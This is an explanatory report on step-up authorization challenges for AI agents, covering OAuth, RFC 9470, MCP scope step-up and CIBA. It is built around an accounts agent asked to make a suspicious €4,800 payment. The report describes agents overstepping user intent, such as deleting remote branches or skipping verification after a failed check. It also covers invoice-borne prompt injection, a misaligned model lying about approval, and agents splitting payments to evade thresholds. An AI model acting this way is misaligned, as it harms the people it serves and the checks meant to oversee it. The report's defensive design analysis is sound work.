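# Step-Up Challenges for Autonomous AI Agents

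## What a step-up challenge is and what it must prove

In a step-up challenge, an online service asks for further proof before it carries out an action, rather than allowing or refusing the action outright. Banks and shops have long used such challenges on people. For example, a customer can view a bank account with only a password but must also provide a code or fingerprint to make a large transfer. Step-up challenges are useful when a request is probably fine but would do real damage if it were not.

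Some of these requests now come from AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through software tools on someone's behalf. An agent has no fingerprint, and its user may be asleep when the challenge arrives. Four kinds of proof could replace the code or fingerprint: approval from the person whose authority the agent is using, proof that this person had already delegated enough authority, a fresh justification for the action, and attestation, which is signed evidence of what software is running and in what environment. To judge these options, we need to know what the human version of the challenge establishes and how much of that is useful when an agent makes the request.

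### The parties and their tokens

Much of the web's technology for this is built on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that without it, people gave their passwords to third-party programs, which stored them and could then do nearly anything the owner could. People could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. In Hardt's example of using OAuth instead, a printing service needs a user's private photos. The user logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a separate credential for the job.

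Put an agent in the printing service's place and there are four parties:

- The human principal is the person whose authority the agent is using (Hardt's term is "resource owner").
- The agent makes the requests. In OAuth's vocabulary it is a "client".
- The resource server holds the data or performs the action, and decides whether a request is good enough.
- The authorization server checks the user and issues access tokens.

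An access token is the credential an agent presents to the resource server to show what it may do. It has a limited lifetime and carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files or making purchases. The agent may also get a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The new token has the same scopes or fewer, and the principal does not have to do anything.

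*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people at OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, recommends that agents use OAuth in this way. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has since adopted the draft. In this scheme, the token contains separate identifiers for the agent and the user, so the resource server can see both.

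Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes the two because either can fail without the other. For example, an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

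### How the challenge works for people

The standard version of the challenge comes from Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, which engineers usually call RFC 9470. Their motivating case is an online shop that wants a stronger login when the price of an item passes some threshold. The shop estimates the threshold as it goes, by logic that the authorization server cannot see, so nobody can settle the requirement in advance when issuing the token. The exchange has six steps:

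1. The client asks the resource server to make the purchase and presents its access token.
2. The resource server finds that the login behind this token was too weak or too old. It refuses the request and states what it would accept.
3. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server, with those requirements attached.
4. The authorization server authenticates the user accordingly and issues a new access token, which contains or points to a record of the login.
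5. The client repeats its request with the new token.
6. The resource server checks the record and completes the purchase.

In step 2, the resource server refuses the request with HTTP status 401 ("Unauthorized") and the error code `insufficient_user_authentication`. It can include two parameters. `acr_values` lists the kinds of authentication the server will accept, in order of preference, and `max_age` sets the maximum number of seconds since the user last actively authenticated. One sample challenge sets `max_age` to five, which in effect requires the user to log in again immediately. The new token then records the kind of authentication in `acr` and the time it took place in `auth_time`. If the user cannot meet the requirement, the authorization server should return an error, because the resource server would reject a weaker token again and the client would be stuck in a loop. If the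 old token also lacked a scope, the resource server may name the missing scope in the same response, an option that protocols for agents have since built on.

A program cannot satisfy `max_age` by renewing its token. Under Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, `auth_time` and `acr` keep the same values in every token that descends from a given login, whether the client refreshed the token or exchanged it for another. If the user logs in at 9:00 and an agent renews the token at 14:00, the new token has an issue time of 14:00 but an `auth_time` of 9:00. A resource server with a `max_age` of 300 seconds compares the current time with `auth_time`, calculates a difference of five hours, and refuses the request. The `auth_time` value advances only when the user answers a prompt from the authorization server.

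Bertocci and Campbell describe "level" and "step up" in their protocol as metaphors, because services share no agreed ranking of authentication methods. Each resource server accepts certain methods, and stepping up means obtaining a token the server accepts after it has rejected another. The new token is not necessarily better for every purpose. A server might require both a strong login and a very short validity period, so the client should keep the old token for routine calls to avoid prompting the user each time. The metaphor should be taken even more loosely for agents, since the proof that suits an agent may have nothing to do with logging in.

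### Why a login does not settle an agent's request

When a person shops online, whoever types the login code is normally the same person who pressed "buy" a moment earlier, so evidence that the right person is present is also fair evidence that this person wants the purchase. When an agent does the shopping, the right person can be present and log in without wanting the purchase the agent is making.

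Suppose the finance manager at a small firm has told an accounts agent to pay one supplier's invoices up to €500 each. The agent holds a valid access token for the firm's bank, with a scope for making payments. An invoice for €4,800 then arrives in the supplier's name, with a new bank account on it, and the agent asks the bank to pay it. The token is genuine, the agent is the one the manager set up, and the manager did log in on Monday to set it up. The bank still can't tell from any of this whether the manager wants the payment made.

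The bank may not know about the €500 limit. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary scope is a yes-or-no permission that can't express finer constraints. Unless someone has built an additional mechanism, the limit exists only in the agent's instructions. The bank can still notice that the sum is unusual and the payee's account is new, and send the RFC 9470 challenge.

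At step 3, the challenge needs a user in front of a browser, so the payment waits until morning. Chen and colleagues observe that OAuth mostly assumes the user is present and approves a fixed set of permissions at the start, while agents may run for hours or days without live supervision.

The agent could instead authenticate itself again with a secret key, as servers routinely do with one another, but the key would show only which software is making the request. The accounts agent would have used the same key for last month's €200 invoice, so the key doesn't resolve the bank's concern about the current request. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that AI agents satisfy none of the usual three factors (something a person is, has or knows), because all three belong to a single body that persists over time and resists copying. That is a bit strong, since software can hold a secret key.

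If the manager is awake and logs in, the bank learns that she is there. But she may believe she is renewing the agent's access for the usual small invoices, since RFC 9470 does not require the login page to show her the payment. The new token is also not tied to this payment. The sample token in RFC 9470 has the scope "purchase" and a lifetime of 2,800 seconds. Unless the resource server also requires a recent login, whoever holds such a token can make any purchase within the scope for about 47 minutes. That is convenient for a shopper, but an agent can make a great many purchases in that time.

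Standards writers have noticed this gap. Chen and colleagues distinguish an agent's general authority from proof, made when the agent acts, that the principal consented to one specific action. For example, permission to book parks is general authority, while a record that the user agreed to book this park, on this date, for $25 is proof of consent. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It keeps RFC 9470 for stronger or fresher user authentication and uses a separate challenge to request authorization of a single transaction. Its example is a £5,000 payment that an agent has tried to make.

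### Five ways the payment could be wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, with examples adapted from the company's log of incidents involving its own agents. A stolen credential is a fifth possible reason.

An overeager agent tries to help but does more than its user would approve. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and it started deleting branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. In another incident, a deployment failed its pre-check, and the agent retried with a flag that skips verification. The accounts agent is overeager if it sees "final notice" on the invoice, weighs the late fee against the €500 limit, and pays.

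Agents make honest mistakes when they misjudge what an action will affect. A user told an agent "cancel my job", and it chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. The accounts agent might apply the limit to each line of an invoice instead of the total, and this invoice might have ten lines of €480, which add up to €4,800.

In prompt injection, instructions hidden in content an agent reads redirect it from its user's task. An attacker could write on the invoice, in white type, that the manager has lifted the limit for this supplier and that the payee's details need updating.

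A misaligned model pursues its own goal. It would make the payment even though it correctly represents that nobody wants it, and it could have written the invoice itself.

The impostor can copy the token and send the bank a payment order directly, without using the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the credentials that agents hold today as exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets. "Bearer" means that whoever has the string can use it. Kasselman and colleagues say an attacker might find one in log files or crash dumps.

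The bank sees the same request in all five cases. What it could learn by questioning the agent, or by making the manager log in again, differs a good deal:

| Case | What the agent's own explanation is worth | Whether a fresh login by the manager stops the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager agent | Probably sincere, and slanted towards paying | Only if she happens to look at the invoice |
| Honest mistake | Sincere and wrong | Only if she happens to look |
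| Prompt injection | The attacker may have dictated it | Only if she happens to look |
| Misaligned model | Nothing, if a lie would serve its goal | Only if she happens to look |
| Impostor with a stolen token | The impostor writes it | Usually, because the impostor cannot log in as her |

So the standard challenge works well in the case it was designed for, which is the last row. The other four rows are the new problem, and a bank that receives the request cannot tell which of the five cases it is dealing with.

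### The confused deputy

Prompt injection has a precedent much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true story" of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied that. Because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

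Every check in this story worked as its designers intended. Hardy attributes the failure to a compiler that "serves two masters". Some of its authority came from the user who ran it and some from its own permission over the directory, and it could not indicate which it was using for each file. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them.

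Tymshare's first repair was a system call that let the compiler switch between its two sources of authority. Soon some applications needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred capabilities, single objects that each identify a file and permit writing to it. To have debugging output written to a file, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, which a user with no right to the billing file would not have.

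The accounts agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The manager gives it authority to pay, but whoever wrote the invoice supplies the account number. The agent combines the two in a payment order that looks valid to the bank.

Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, for example with Hardy's capabilities, but a language model is harder to fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". It takes in its instructions and any outside content as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no internal boundary between the two. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this. The recommended defences therefore sit outside the model, in ordinary code that constrains what the system can do.

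The same post repeats a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the accounts agent from paying invoices. Suppliers have no right to move money out of the firm's account, so neither would an agent that had just read a supplier's invoice. A step-up challenge can restore the missing authority, provided that it comes from a source that whoever wrote the invoice does not control.

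### What passing should tell the bank

Say that the bank challenges the €4,800 payment and the challenge succeeds. How much has the bank learned?

In this report, an action is authorized if the person entitled to decide wants exactly that action, knowing what it does and whom it pays. The €4,800 payment may well be authorized, even though it lies outside the agent's standing instructions. The manager might have ordered a new printer, and the supplier might really have changed banks. A payment that a fraudster tricks the manager into approving is unauthorized, so a challenge that lets it through has failed.

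The value of a pass then comes down to one fraction, the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | authorized) ÷ P(pass | unauthorized)

The top of the ratio is the chance that a legitimate action passes the challenge, and the bottom is the chance that an illegitimate one does. The false-block rate, *f*, is the share of legitimate actions that the challenge refuses. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of unauthorized or dangerous actions that it lets through, so the ratio is (1 − *f*) ÷ *m*. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action is authorized after it passes equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

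Suppose a bank challenges 1,000 suspicious payments, of which 800 are authorized and 200 are not. If the challenge wrongly blocks 5% of the authorized payments and misses 5% of the unauthorized ones, the ratio of their pass rates is 19. The challenge lets through 760 authorized payments and 10 unauthorized ones, which reduces the unauthorized share from 20% to 1.3%. If it instead misses 80% of the unauthorized payments, the ratio drops to about 1.2 and 160 of them go through. The bank has then delayed 1,000 payments and refused 40 authorized ones, but the unauthorized share has only fallen from 20% to 17%.

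If requests that deserve approval and requests that don't are equally likely to pass a challenge (a likelihood ratio of 1), passing doesn't change the odds that a request deserves approval, however elaborate the procedure. A high pass rate alone doesn't show that a challenge has this problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts. That rate could come from a useless check or from a good check on requests that mostly deserved approval.

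The ratio also depends on which of the five cases the bank faces. A fresh login has a high ratio against impostors, but its ratio against an overeager agent is close to 1, because the manager can log in equally well whether or not the agent has overstepped. A single figure for a challenge hides this difference, and the figure for impostors will usually be the highest.

### What the challenge therefore needs

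Most of the further requirements follow from asking how the bottom of the fraction could creep upwards.

An agent's own claim that an action was approved is weak evidence. The agent can write "The manager approved this" as easily when it is false as when it is true, so the ratio for that sentence, taken alone, is near 1. The ratio might even fall below 1 if a fraudster takes more trouble over the paperwork than an honest supplier does. In Claude Code, a separate model reviews the agent's proposed actions and decides whether they may run. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from this reviewer because the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier, and the reviewer might believe it. Kasselman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a click on "yes" in the agent's own window, which they do not count as authorization until it is bound to a grant from the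 authorization server. They also want credentials kept out of the language model's reach, since an injected instruction could otherwise get the model to use or disclose them. The agent can still carry evidence between servers. In Rosomakho's design, it relays a challenge signed by the resource server but may not alter it, and the approver's screen must use the signed text rather than the agent's description of it.

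Evidence also goes stale. Suppose the manager approves the new bank account on Monday, and on Tuesday the supplier phones to say that someone has broken into its mailbox. The manager's approval was sincere, but the agent can no longer rely on it. RFC 9470 covers how recent a login must be, but an agent's challenge must establish that the decision is recent. Rosomakho's sample challenge expires 300 seconds after it is issued. The right time limit presumably depends on how quickly the facts behind a decision can change, and the bank account on an invoice can change very quickly.

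An approval should work only once. Otherwise the agent, or someone who has copied the approval, could reuse one approval of a €4,800 transfer to make nine more of the same amount, all of which would be certain to pass. To prevent this, the resource server usually records a unique number and refuses to accept it a second time. Rosomakho puts one number on the challenge and another on the transaction. Because agents repeat requests after network failures, the server should answer a repeat of the same payment with the earlier result, without moving the money again.

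Action binding ties an approval or credential to one exact action, so that it is useless for any other. Without it, approval for a €480 payment could be used to make a €4,800 one. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token and raises the transaction amount, and they recommend tokens that stop working if anyone changes the transaction's details. Choosing which details to bind is difficult. Rosomakho's sample lists the amount, the currency and the payee's name, but not the payee's account number. The sample is only an illustration, and the draft lets implementers add fields, but a bank that bound only those listed would let the accounts agent send £5,000 to a fraudster's account under the supplier's name. The new account number is what makes the invoice suspicious, so the approval has to cover it. Hardy's capability is similar in that the object that gives permission also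 fixes what the permission is for.

Finally, a challenge that gets no reply must count as refused. Silence will be common with agents, because people use them so that they can do other things. Take the earlier challenge, with its 5% error rates, and suppose that half of all requests get no reply. If the bank treats silence as consent, authorized payments pass 97.5% of the time and unauthorized ones 52.5%, so the ratio falls from 19 to about 1.9. An attacker can lower the ratio further by sending the request at three in the morning. If the bank treats silence as refusal, the ratio stays at 19, but half of the legitimate payments have to wait.

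Kasselman and colleagues set a stricter rule, under which an authorization server that wants the user's explicit confirmation should either obtain it or decline the request. Repeated attempts also need a limit. If each try at a challenge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing, an agent with three tries would succeed 14% of the time, and one with twenty tries 64% of the time. Claude Code's automatic mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, and asks the user. If no user is available, it terminates the process. The accounts agent's invoice would then go unpaid overnight, and the firm might owe a late fee.

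## How a service tells an agent that it needs more authorization

A service should let most of an agent's requests through without a challenge. It needs to identify the few that should be challenged, because even an excellent approval process can't protect a payment that doesn't trigger it. It also needs to tell the agent's software what would satisfy the challenge.

### Who decides that a challenge is due

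An agent's action is allowed or blocked at the tool call, when the agent asks a program outside the model to read, write, send or pay for something. Security engineers call the code that can block the call a policy enforcement point. It may consult a separate policy decision point, which checks the call against written rules and returns "allow" or "deny". A step-up challenge is a third possible response, which tells the agent that the call needs more authorization.

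Surapani and colleagues list six places to put the enforcement point, ranging from a guard beside the model to the service that holds the resource. A guard beside the model has access to the agent's task, but the agent may reach the tool by a route that avoids the guard. A check at the service is much harder to avoid but has less context. In one of their examples, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and an invitation contains a line telling the assistant to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The email service receives only a valid token and an external recipient, so it can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. Unless it can issue a challenge, it has to block all external mail or let this message out.

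The bank that receives the accounts agent's €4,800 payment is in the same position as the email service. A draft profile from the OpenID Foundation (2026) would give services more information. It calls for a policy check on every tool call, covering the agent's identity, the user it acts for, the specific resource and details such as the call's parameters. The bank would then know which agent was paying whom, and for which firm. It would not know that the account number came from an email attachment unless someone also supplied that history.

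### The usual triggers

The simplest trigger for a step-up challenge is the amount, because the request includes it. Another is irreversibility, so permanently deleting a file deserves more caution than moving it to a recycling bin, where a mistake can still be undone.

A new recipient is often a stronger sign of fraud than a large sum. The account number on the accounts agent's invoice would be suspicious even if the invoice were for €48, because a fraudster usually needs the firm to pay an account it has never paid before. A fraudster can get around this trigger by sending a €5 invoice first if one successful payment is enough to make a recipient familiar. The fourth common trigger is sensitive data, such as salaries or health records, and it works only if someone has labelled the data.

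Surapani and colleagues would combine signals like these into a risk score, along with influence from untrusted content and departures from the agent's normal behaviour. They would let low-risk reads proceed with a narrow token and a log entry, have the server check medium-risk operations, and return to the human principal for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments. The score should only determine whether an otherwise permitted action needs a challenge. A firm that never allows personal data to leave without explicit approval should enforce that with a fixed rule that a low score can't override.

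Elaborate checks also take time. Surapani and colleagues estimate that an ordinary permission lookup takes microseconds, while a check based on the task and the origin of each argument could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, a job with 200 tool calls would take 20 seconds longer. A service could reserve the slow check for doubtful calls, but an attacker could then use up the service's capacity by sending many doubtful calls.

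### Large actions split into small ones

Suppose the bank challenges every payment above €500. An agent can still move €4,800 without a challenge by making ten payments of €480. It may do this without bad intentions, by applying the limit to each line of the invoice.

With a threshold of *t* per payment, an agent that makes *n* payments can move up to *n* × *t* unchallenged. Lowering the threshold to €100 doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can still move the same €4,800 in 48 payments, and the bank interrupts the manager over nearly every legitimate invoice.

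The bank also needs a limit on the total. It can keep a running sum, *S*, of recent payments and challenge a new payment of *x* whenever *S* + *x* exceeds a limit, *L*. With a limit of €1,000 over 24 hours, two payments of €480 go through and a third triggers a challenge, because it would bring the total to €1,440. The agent can't send more than €1,000 in that period without a challenge, however it divides the money.

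The details of the counter matter a good deal:

- If the sum resets at midnight, an agent can pay €960 just before and €960 just after. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this.
- If ten requests arrive together, each may find a total of zero. The bank has to reserve the money for one request before it checks the next.
- If the bank counts per token, the agent can start again from zero with a new token. Counting per account avoids that, and also covers any sub-agents.
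- A patient agent could pay €960 a day and move €28,800 in 30 days, so the bank needs a monthly limit too.

Limits on total payments also interrupt legitimate work. A firm that pays twelve €200 invoices on the last day of the month would face the challenge at the sixth. If the firm has accounts at two banks, neither can calculate its total payments.

Surapani and colleagues name two principal unresolved gaps in agent authorization, which are enforcement at the moment of the call and limits on the information an agent accumulates ("aggregation bounds"). An assistant with access to a calendar, location data, emails and contacts might infer a relationship that none of those sources discloses alone. They rated ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements, and aggregation bounds were the only requirement on which no family scored better than "partial". A bank can add €480 to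 €480, but a service can't total facts in the same way, because a second fact may add nothing or may reveal something when combined with the first. A service can cap the number of records an agent reads, which stops bulk copying but not an inference from three records.

### The step-up flow in the Model Context Protocol

A service that decides to challenge a request must tell the agent's software. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. MCP's *Authorization* specification (28 July 2026 revision) treats a protected tool server as an OAuth resource server. The client, which is the software around the model, holds the tokens and sends the requests. Support for authorization is optional, and the specification covers only servers that clients reach over HTTP.

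Take an agent whose token has the scope `files:read` and which now tries to save a file. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The client calls the tool with its current token.
2. The server refuses with HTTP status 403 ("Forbidden") and the error code `insufficient_scope`. It names the scope it needs, `files:write`, and gives the address of a document that identifies its authorization server.
3. The client combines the new scope with those it has requested before, which makes `files:read files:write`.
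4. The client sends the authorization server a new request for the combined set. If the client is acting for a user, this normally opens a browser page where the user can agree.
5. The authorization server issues a new token.
6. The client repeats the original call. If the call keeps failing, the client should give up after a few attempts and treat the refusal as permanent.

Under the Model Context Protocol, servers should name every scope an operation needs in a single challenge, because requesting them one at a time would make the user approve the same action several times. Servers may also choose the scopes based on the arguments of the call. For example, a bank could accept an ordinary `payments` scope for amounts up to €500 and require `payments:large` above that. Choosing scopes this way is enough to implement most of the triggers described earlier.

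Clients can get stuck without step 3. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes a test of the protocol's official TypeScript toolkit at WunderGraph, a company that sells software for connecting agents to company data. The agent had permission to read employee records and tried to update one. The toolkit requested only the write scope, which replaced the read scope. The next read failed, so the toolkit requested only the read scope and lost the write scope. This cycle repeated endlessly, and the browser opened for approval each time. Soormally proposed that clients combine old and new scopes, and the July revision contains that rule.

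The flow differs when a client uses its own credentials and acts for itself rather than for a user. Under the specification, a client acting for a user should attempt the step-up, but a client acting for itself may either attempt it or abort at once, presumably because it has nobody to ask. The authorization server applies whatever policy an administrator has set. If that policy allows the accounts agent to have `payments:large`, the server grants it within moments; otherwise, the server refuses. Unless the policy also uses other evidence about the payment, the result is the same whether the invoice is genuine or forged, so the step-up doesn't help separate authorized payments from unauthorized ones.

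### Wider permission is not agreement to an action

MCP's flow asks for wider permission, but even with a user involved, it does not check that a person is present or agrees to this action. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, points out that MCP's list of underlying standards omits RFC 9470, and that MCP's authorization text omits the RFC's terms for the strength and recency of a login. MCP makes the authorization server responsible for interacting with the user "if necessary", so a server that remembers the manager's earlier consent and still has her browser session might issue the wider token without showing her anything.

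If the manager does see a page, it will normally describe a scope. She may agree to `payments:large` because she is expecting the invoice for a new printer. Her consent then covers every large payment until the token expires, including the €4,800 payment to a fraudster's account. The challenge, like a fresh login, therefore gives little protection except against an impostor with a stolen access token.

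The flow still helps limit damage. An agent that starts with read access can't delete anything until it asks for more access, so an attacker who injects an instruction early has little authority to misuse. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues treat the flow as a partial form of just-in-time authorization, in which a system grants a permission only when a task needs it.

### The cost of accumulating scopes

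The rule that stopped Soormally's endless loop gradually undoes this benefit. Each step-up adds a scope, and nothing in the flow removes it when the task ends. An accounts agent might start the day with permission to read invoices, then gain permission to add payees, and later to pay them. After that, an instruction hidden in an invoice could get the agent to add a fraudster as a payee and send the money.

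The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of scopes. Three scopes can form three pairs, and ten can form 45. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, where neither step is forbidden by itself. A user who approves scopes one at a time is never asked to approve the pair.

MCP partly limits the problem by requiring the client to name the server for which it wants a token, and requiring servers to reject tokens issued for other servers. A thief who copies the bank's token therefore can't use it to read the firm's email. The restriction protects less against prompt injection, because the misled agent's client holds tokens for both services.

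Step 3 may create another problem because the client is supposed to include the scopes it previously *requested*, and the user may have refused some of them. If developers follow the text literally, a permission that the manager refused in the morning will reappear in the next request, next to one she wants to grant.

An alternative is to keep separate tokens and use the narrowest one that works for each call, much as RFC 9470 advises clients to keep an old token for routine use. This limits what a thief gets from any one token. It protects against a misled agent only if the client also discards the powerful token after use, but then the user has to approve the next payment afresh, which becomes tedious in long tasks. A draft on scope aggregation submitted to the IETF considers an agent that works through many steps and may have to return for authorization whenever its token lacks a scope.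 Requesting everything at the start would avoid the interruptions, but would give the agent all its authority before it had read its first document. A short-lived token seems worth the extra prompts for payments and deletions, but probably not for reading more files in the same folder.

### Asking for one exact transaction

A service can avoid much of this by asking for authorization of the transaction itself. *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto*, a June 2025 draft by Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, proposed a new error code for this, `insufficient_authorization`. The service refuses the request with status 403 and can attach a description of exactly what the new token must contain.

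In the draft's payment example, the service asks for authorization to pay €123.50 to "Merchant A", giving the merchant's account number and a payment reference. The client sends these details to the authorization server using Rich Authorization Requests, an existing OAuth extension that lets a request contain structured data as well as scope names. The resulting token can carry the transaction's details back to the service. For the accounts agent, the bank could specify the amount, the supplier and the suspicious new account, so that the manager's consent to paying for a printer would not cover anything else.

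The draft leaves two problems open. It doesn't define how a client should respond, so a client could receive a clear challenge and do nothing useful with it. Lombardo and colleagues also warn that the challenge could leak information. Someone with a stolen token might send trial requests to learn about a customer from the details in the responses.

The draft expired on 1 January 2026 without becoming a standard, but its main idea has survived in a later draft. Yaron Zehavi, one of its four authors, developed a separate proposal, and the IETF's OAuth working group published its own version of that proposal in August. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026) keeps the error code, changes the status to 401 and puts the required details in the response header. It formally replaces only Zehavi's individual draft, although it does much the same job as the one by Lombardo and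 colleagues. It is still a draft, and this version expires on 24 February 2027.

Zehavi's draft also sorts out which error a service should use when a token is valid but falls short:

| Error code | What the service asks for | What the new token shows or permits |
|---|---|---|
| `insufficient_user_authentication` | A stronger or more recent login | The user logged in that way, at that time |
| `insufficient_scope` | A named permission | Any action within the permission |
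| `insufficient_authorization` | Specified details of an action | Actions that fit the approved details |

The new draft also lets a client retry with a suitable token it already has and then make one fresh authorization attempt, after which it should stop. To limit leaks, the service should leave sensitive data out of the challenge and may refer to an account by a label such as "account_1a". The authorization server must then translate the label before the manager can notice that the account has changed.

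*RAR Metadata & Error Remediation*, Zehavi's slides for an IETF meeting in Vienna, describes the service's demand as unsigned, so a compromised client could alter it on the way to the authorization server. Rosomakho's signed challenge prevents this. An unsigned challenge can still be safe if the authorization server shows the manager exactly what it will put in the token and the bank compares the token with the payment. If the client swaps the account number, either the manager sees the wrong account or the bank refuses the payment.

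Zehavi allows clients to reuse some tokens, even ones issued for exact details, and gives the example of a recurring direct debit token for up to $100 that also covers a debit of $80. Five debits of $80 would each fit within that limit but total $400. If the customer meant to allow $100 in all, the service has to track the total itself.

### What client software does with a challenge

The evidence on client support, mostly bug reports and code changes, suggests that support was patchy in early 2026 and has been improving. Surapani and colleagues found nothing in their sources on how widely developers have adopted MCP's step-up flow.

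In February 2026, gurudatta-stripe reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the coding program Cursor displayed the error but offered no way to grant the missing permission during the session. The user had to log out completely and go through consent again. Someone who replied on Cursor's forum had trouble finding any MCP server that used scopes in this way, because the ones they used gave the agent the same permissions as the user's account, which left no wider permission to request.

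Developer toolkits have started to add support for step-up challenges. In March, SamMorrowDrums (2026) proposed code for the TypeScript toolkit in *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*. The code checks a token's scopes before a tool runs and sends the 403 response if they are insufficient. In June, koic (2026) added the client's half of the exchange to the Ruby toolkit in *Re-run OAuth flow on 403 insufficient_scope (step-up)*. Support for exact transactions is at an earlier stage. Zehavi's slides list MCP, Raiffeisen Bank International and the Norwegian healthcare provider HelseID under interest or adoption, without distinguishing the two, and the July revision of MCP's authorization text does not include the new error code.

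Clients also differ in where they look for the challenge. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, notes that the documentation for OpenAI's Apps SDK puts the challenge inside the tool's result. The result carries an error flag, a line of text and a separate field with the OAuth details. A client that recognizes the field can start the authorization flow. A client that looks for a 403 response may miss the challenge and pass the text to the model as the output of a failed tool call.

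The model then has to decide how to respond to the failure, and models that run agents tend to look for ways around obstacles, like the agent that bypassed a failed deployment check. An accounts agent that reads "permission required for payments above €500" could decide to pay in instalments. It might also tell the manager to log in again with full permissions, which would end the errors but remove the protection. Since the text arrives through the same channel as everything else the model reads, an attacker can also put a false "authorization required" message in a document, with a link to a fake login page.

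Ordinary code in the client should therefore recognize the challenge, hold the action and tell the model only that the action is waiting for a decision. The bank can't verify that every client does this. If the accounts agent tries instalments of €480, the bank's €1,000 limit will stop the third, but the fraudster will already have received €960.

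## Asking the human principal: how approval is obtained and tied to one action

Suppose the bank notices the new account number on the accounts agent's €4,800 payment and issues a challenge, and the agent's client puts the payment on hold. Someone now has to ask the finance manager to approve it. The bank needs a procedure in which only she can give approval, and her approval releases only the payment she saw. No protocol can make her read the request carefully, but careful reading does little good if the agent can write the question, supply the answer or alter the payment afterwards.

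### A question in the agent's own window

The simplest method is for the agent to ask in its own chat window and wait for the manager to type "yes". This works reasonably well when the agent is overeager or honestly mistaken, because it describes the payment as it understands it and stops if she says no. It works badly when an attacker controls the agent, because the agent writes the question and may also be able to write the reply.

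*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a two-part test. An approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent can't produce the approval and it covers exactly the action that runs. A "yes" in the chat fails the first part. The paper cites *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted a manipulative email, then tried to verify their owner through a Discord account that an attacker might already have controlled.

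A service can ask for approval somewhere the agent can't reach, such as on the manager's phone. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an agent controls the computer between a person and a service, the service needs a trusted device outside the agent's control to tell the person's approval from the agent's. It also proves that having such a device is not sufficient.

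### CIBA: sending the question to a phone

The standard protocol for obtaining this approval is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies it for situations such as a bank teller checking a customer's identity or a driver paying at a petrol pump. The person deals with the business on one device and approves on another, with no browser redirect between them. That suits an agent whose user is elsewhere, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend CIBA for getting human confirmation.

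For the accounts agent, the exchange would go like this:

1. The agent's client sends a request straight to the authorization server. It proves its own identity, lists the scopes it wants and gives exactly one hint about whom to ask, such as the manager's email address. It may also include a short `binding_message` for her to read and a `requested_expiry`.
2. The server checks the client and the hint, then immediately returns an `auth_req_id`, a random identifier for this request, along with its lifetime. The lifetime in the specification's example is 120 seconds.
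3. The server contacts the manager's phone. She authenticates herself there and approves or refuses.
4. The client collects the result in one of three ways. In poll mode, it keeps asking the server, by default at least five seconds apart. In ping mode, the server notifies the client that a result is ready and the client fetches it. In push mode, the server sends the tokens directly.
5. If the manager approved, the client receives an access token to present to the bank. The `auth_req_id` works only for the client that requested it, and stops working once that client has redeemed it.

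The agent never handles the manager's login credentials, and it can do other work while it waits. But it still receives an ordinary access token. The bank has to rely on the authorization server's assurance that the manager agreed, because it has no signature from her to check. If the request contained only the scope `payments:large`, the token has the same weakness as in MCP's step-up flow. Developers can avoid this weakness by combining CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests.

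### Who writes the message on the phone

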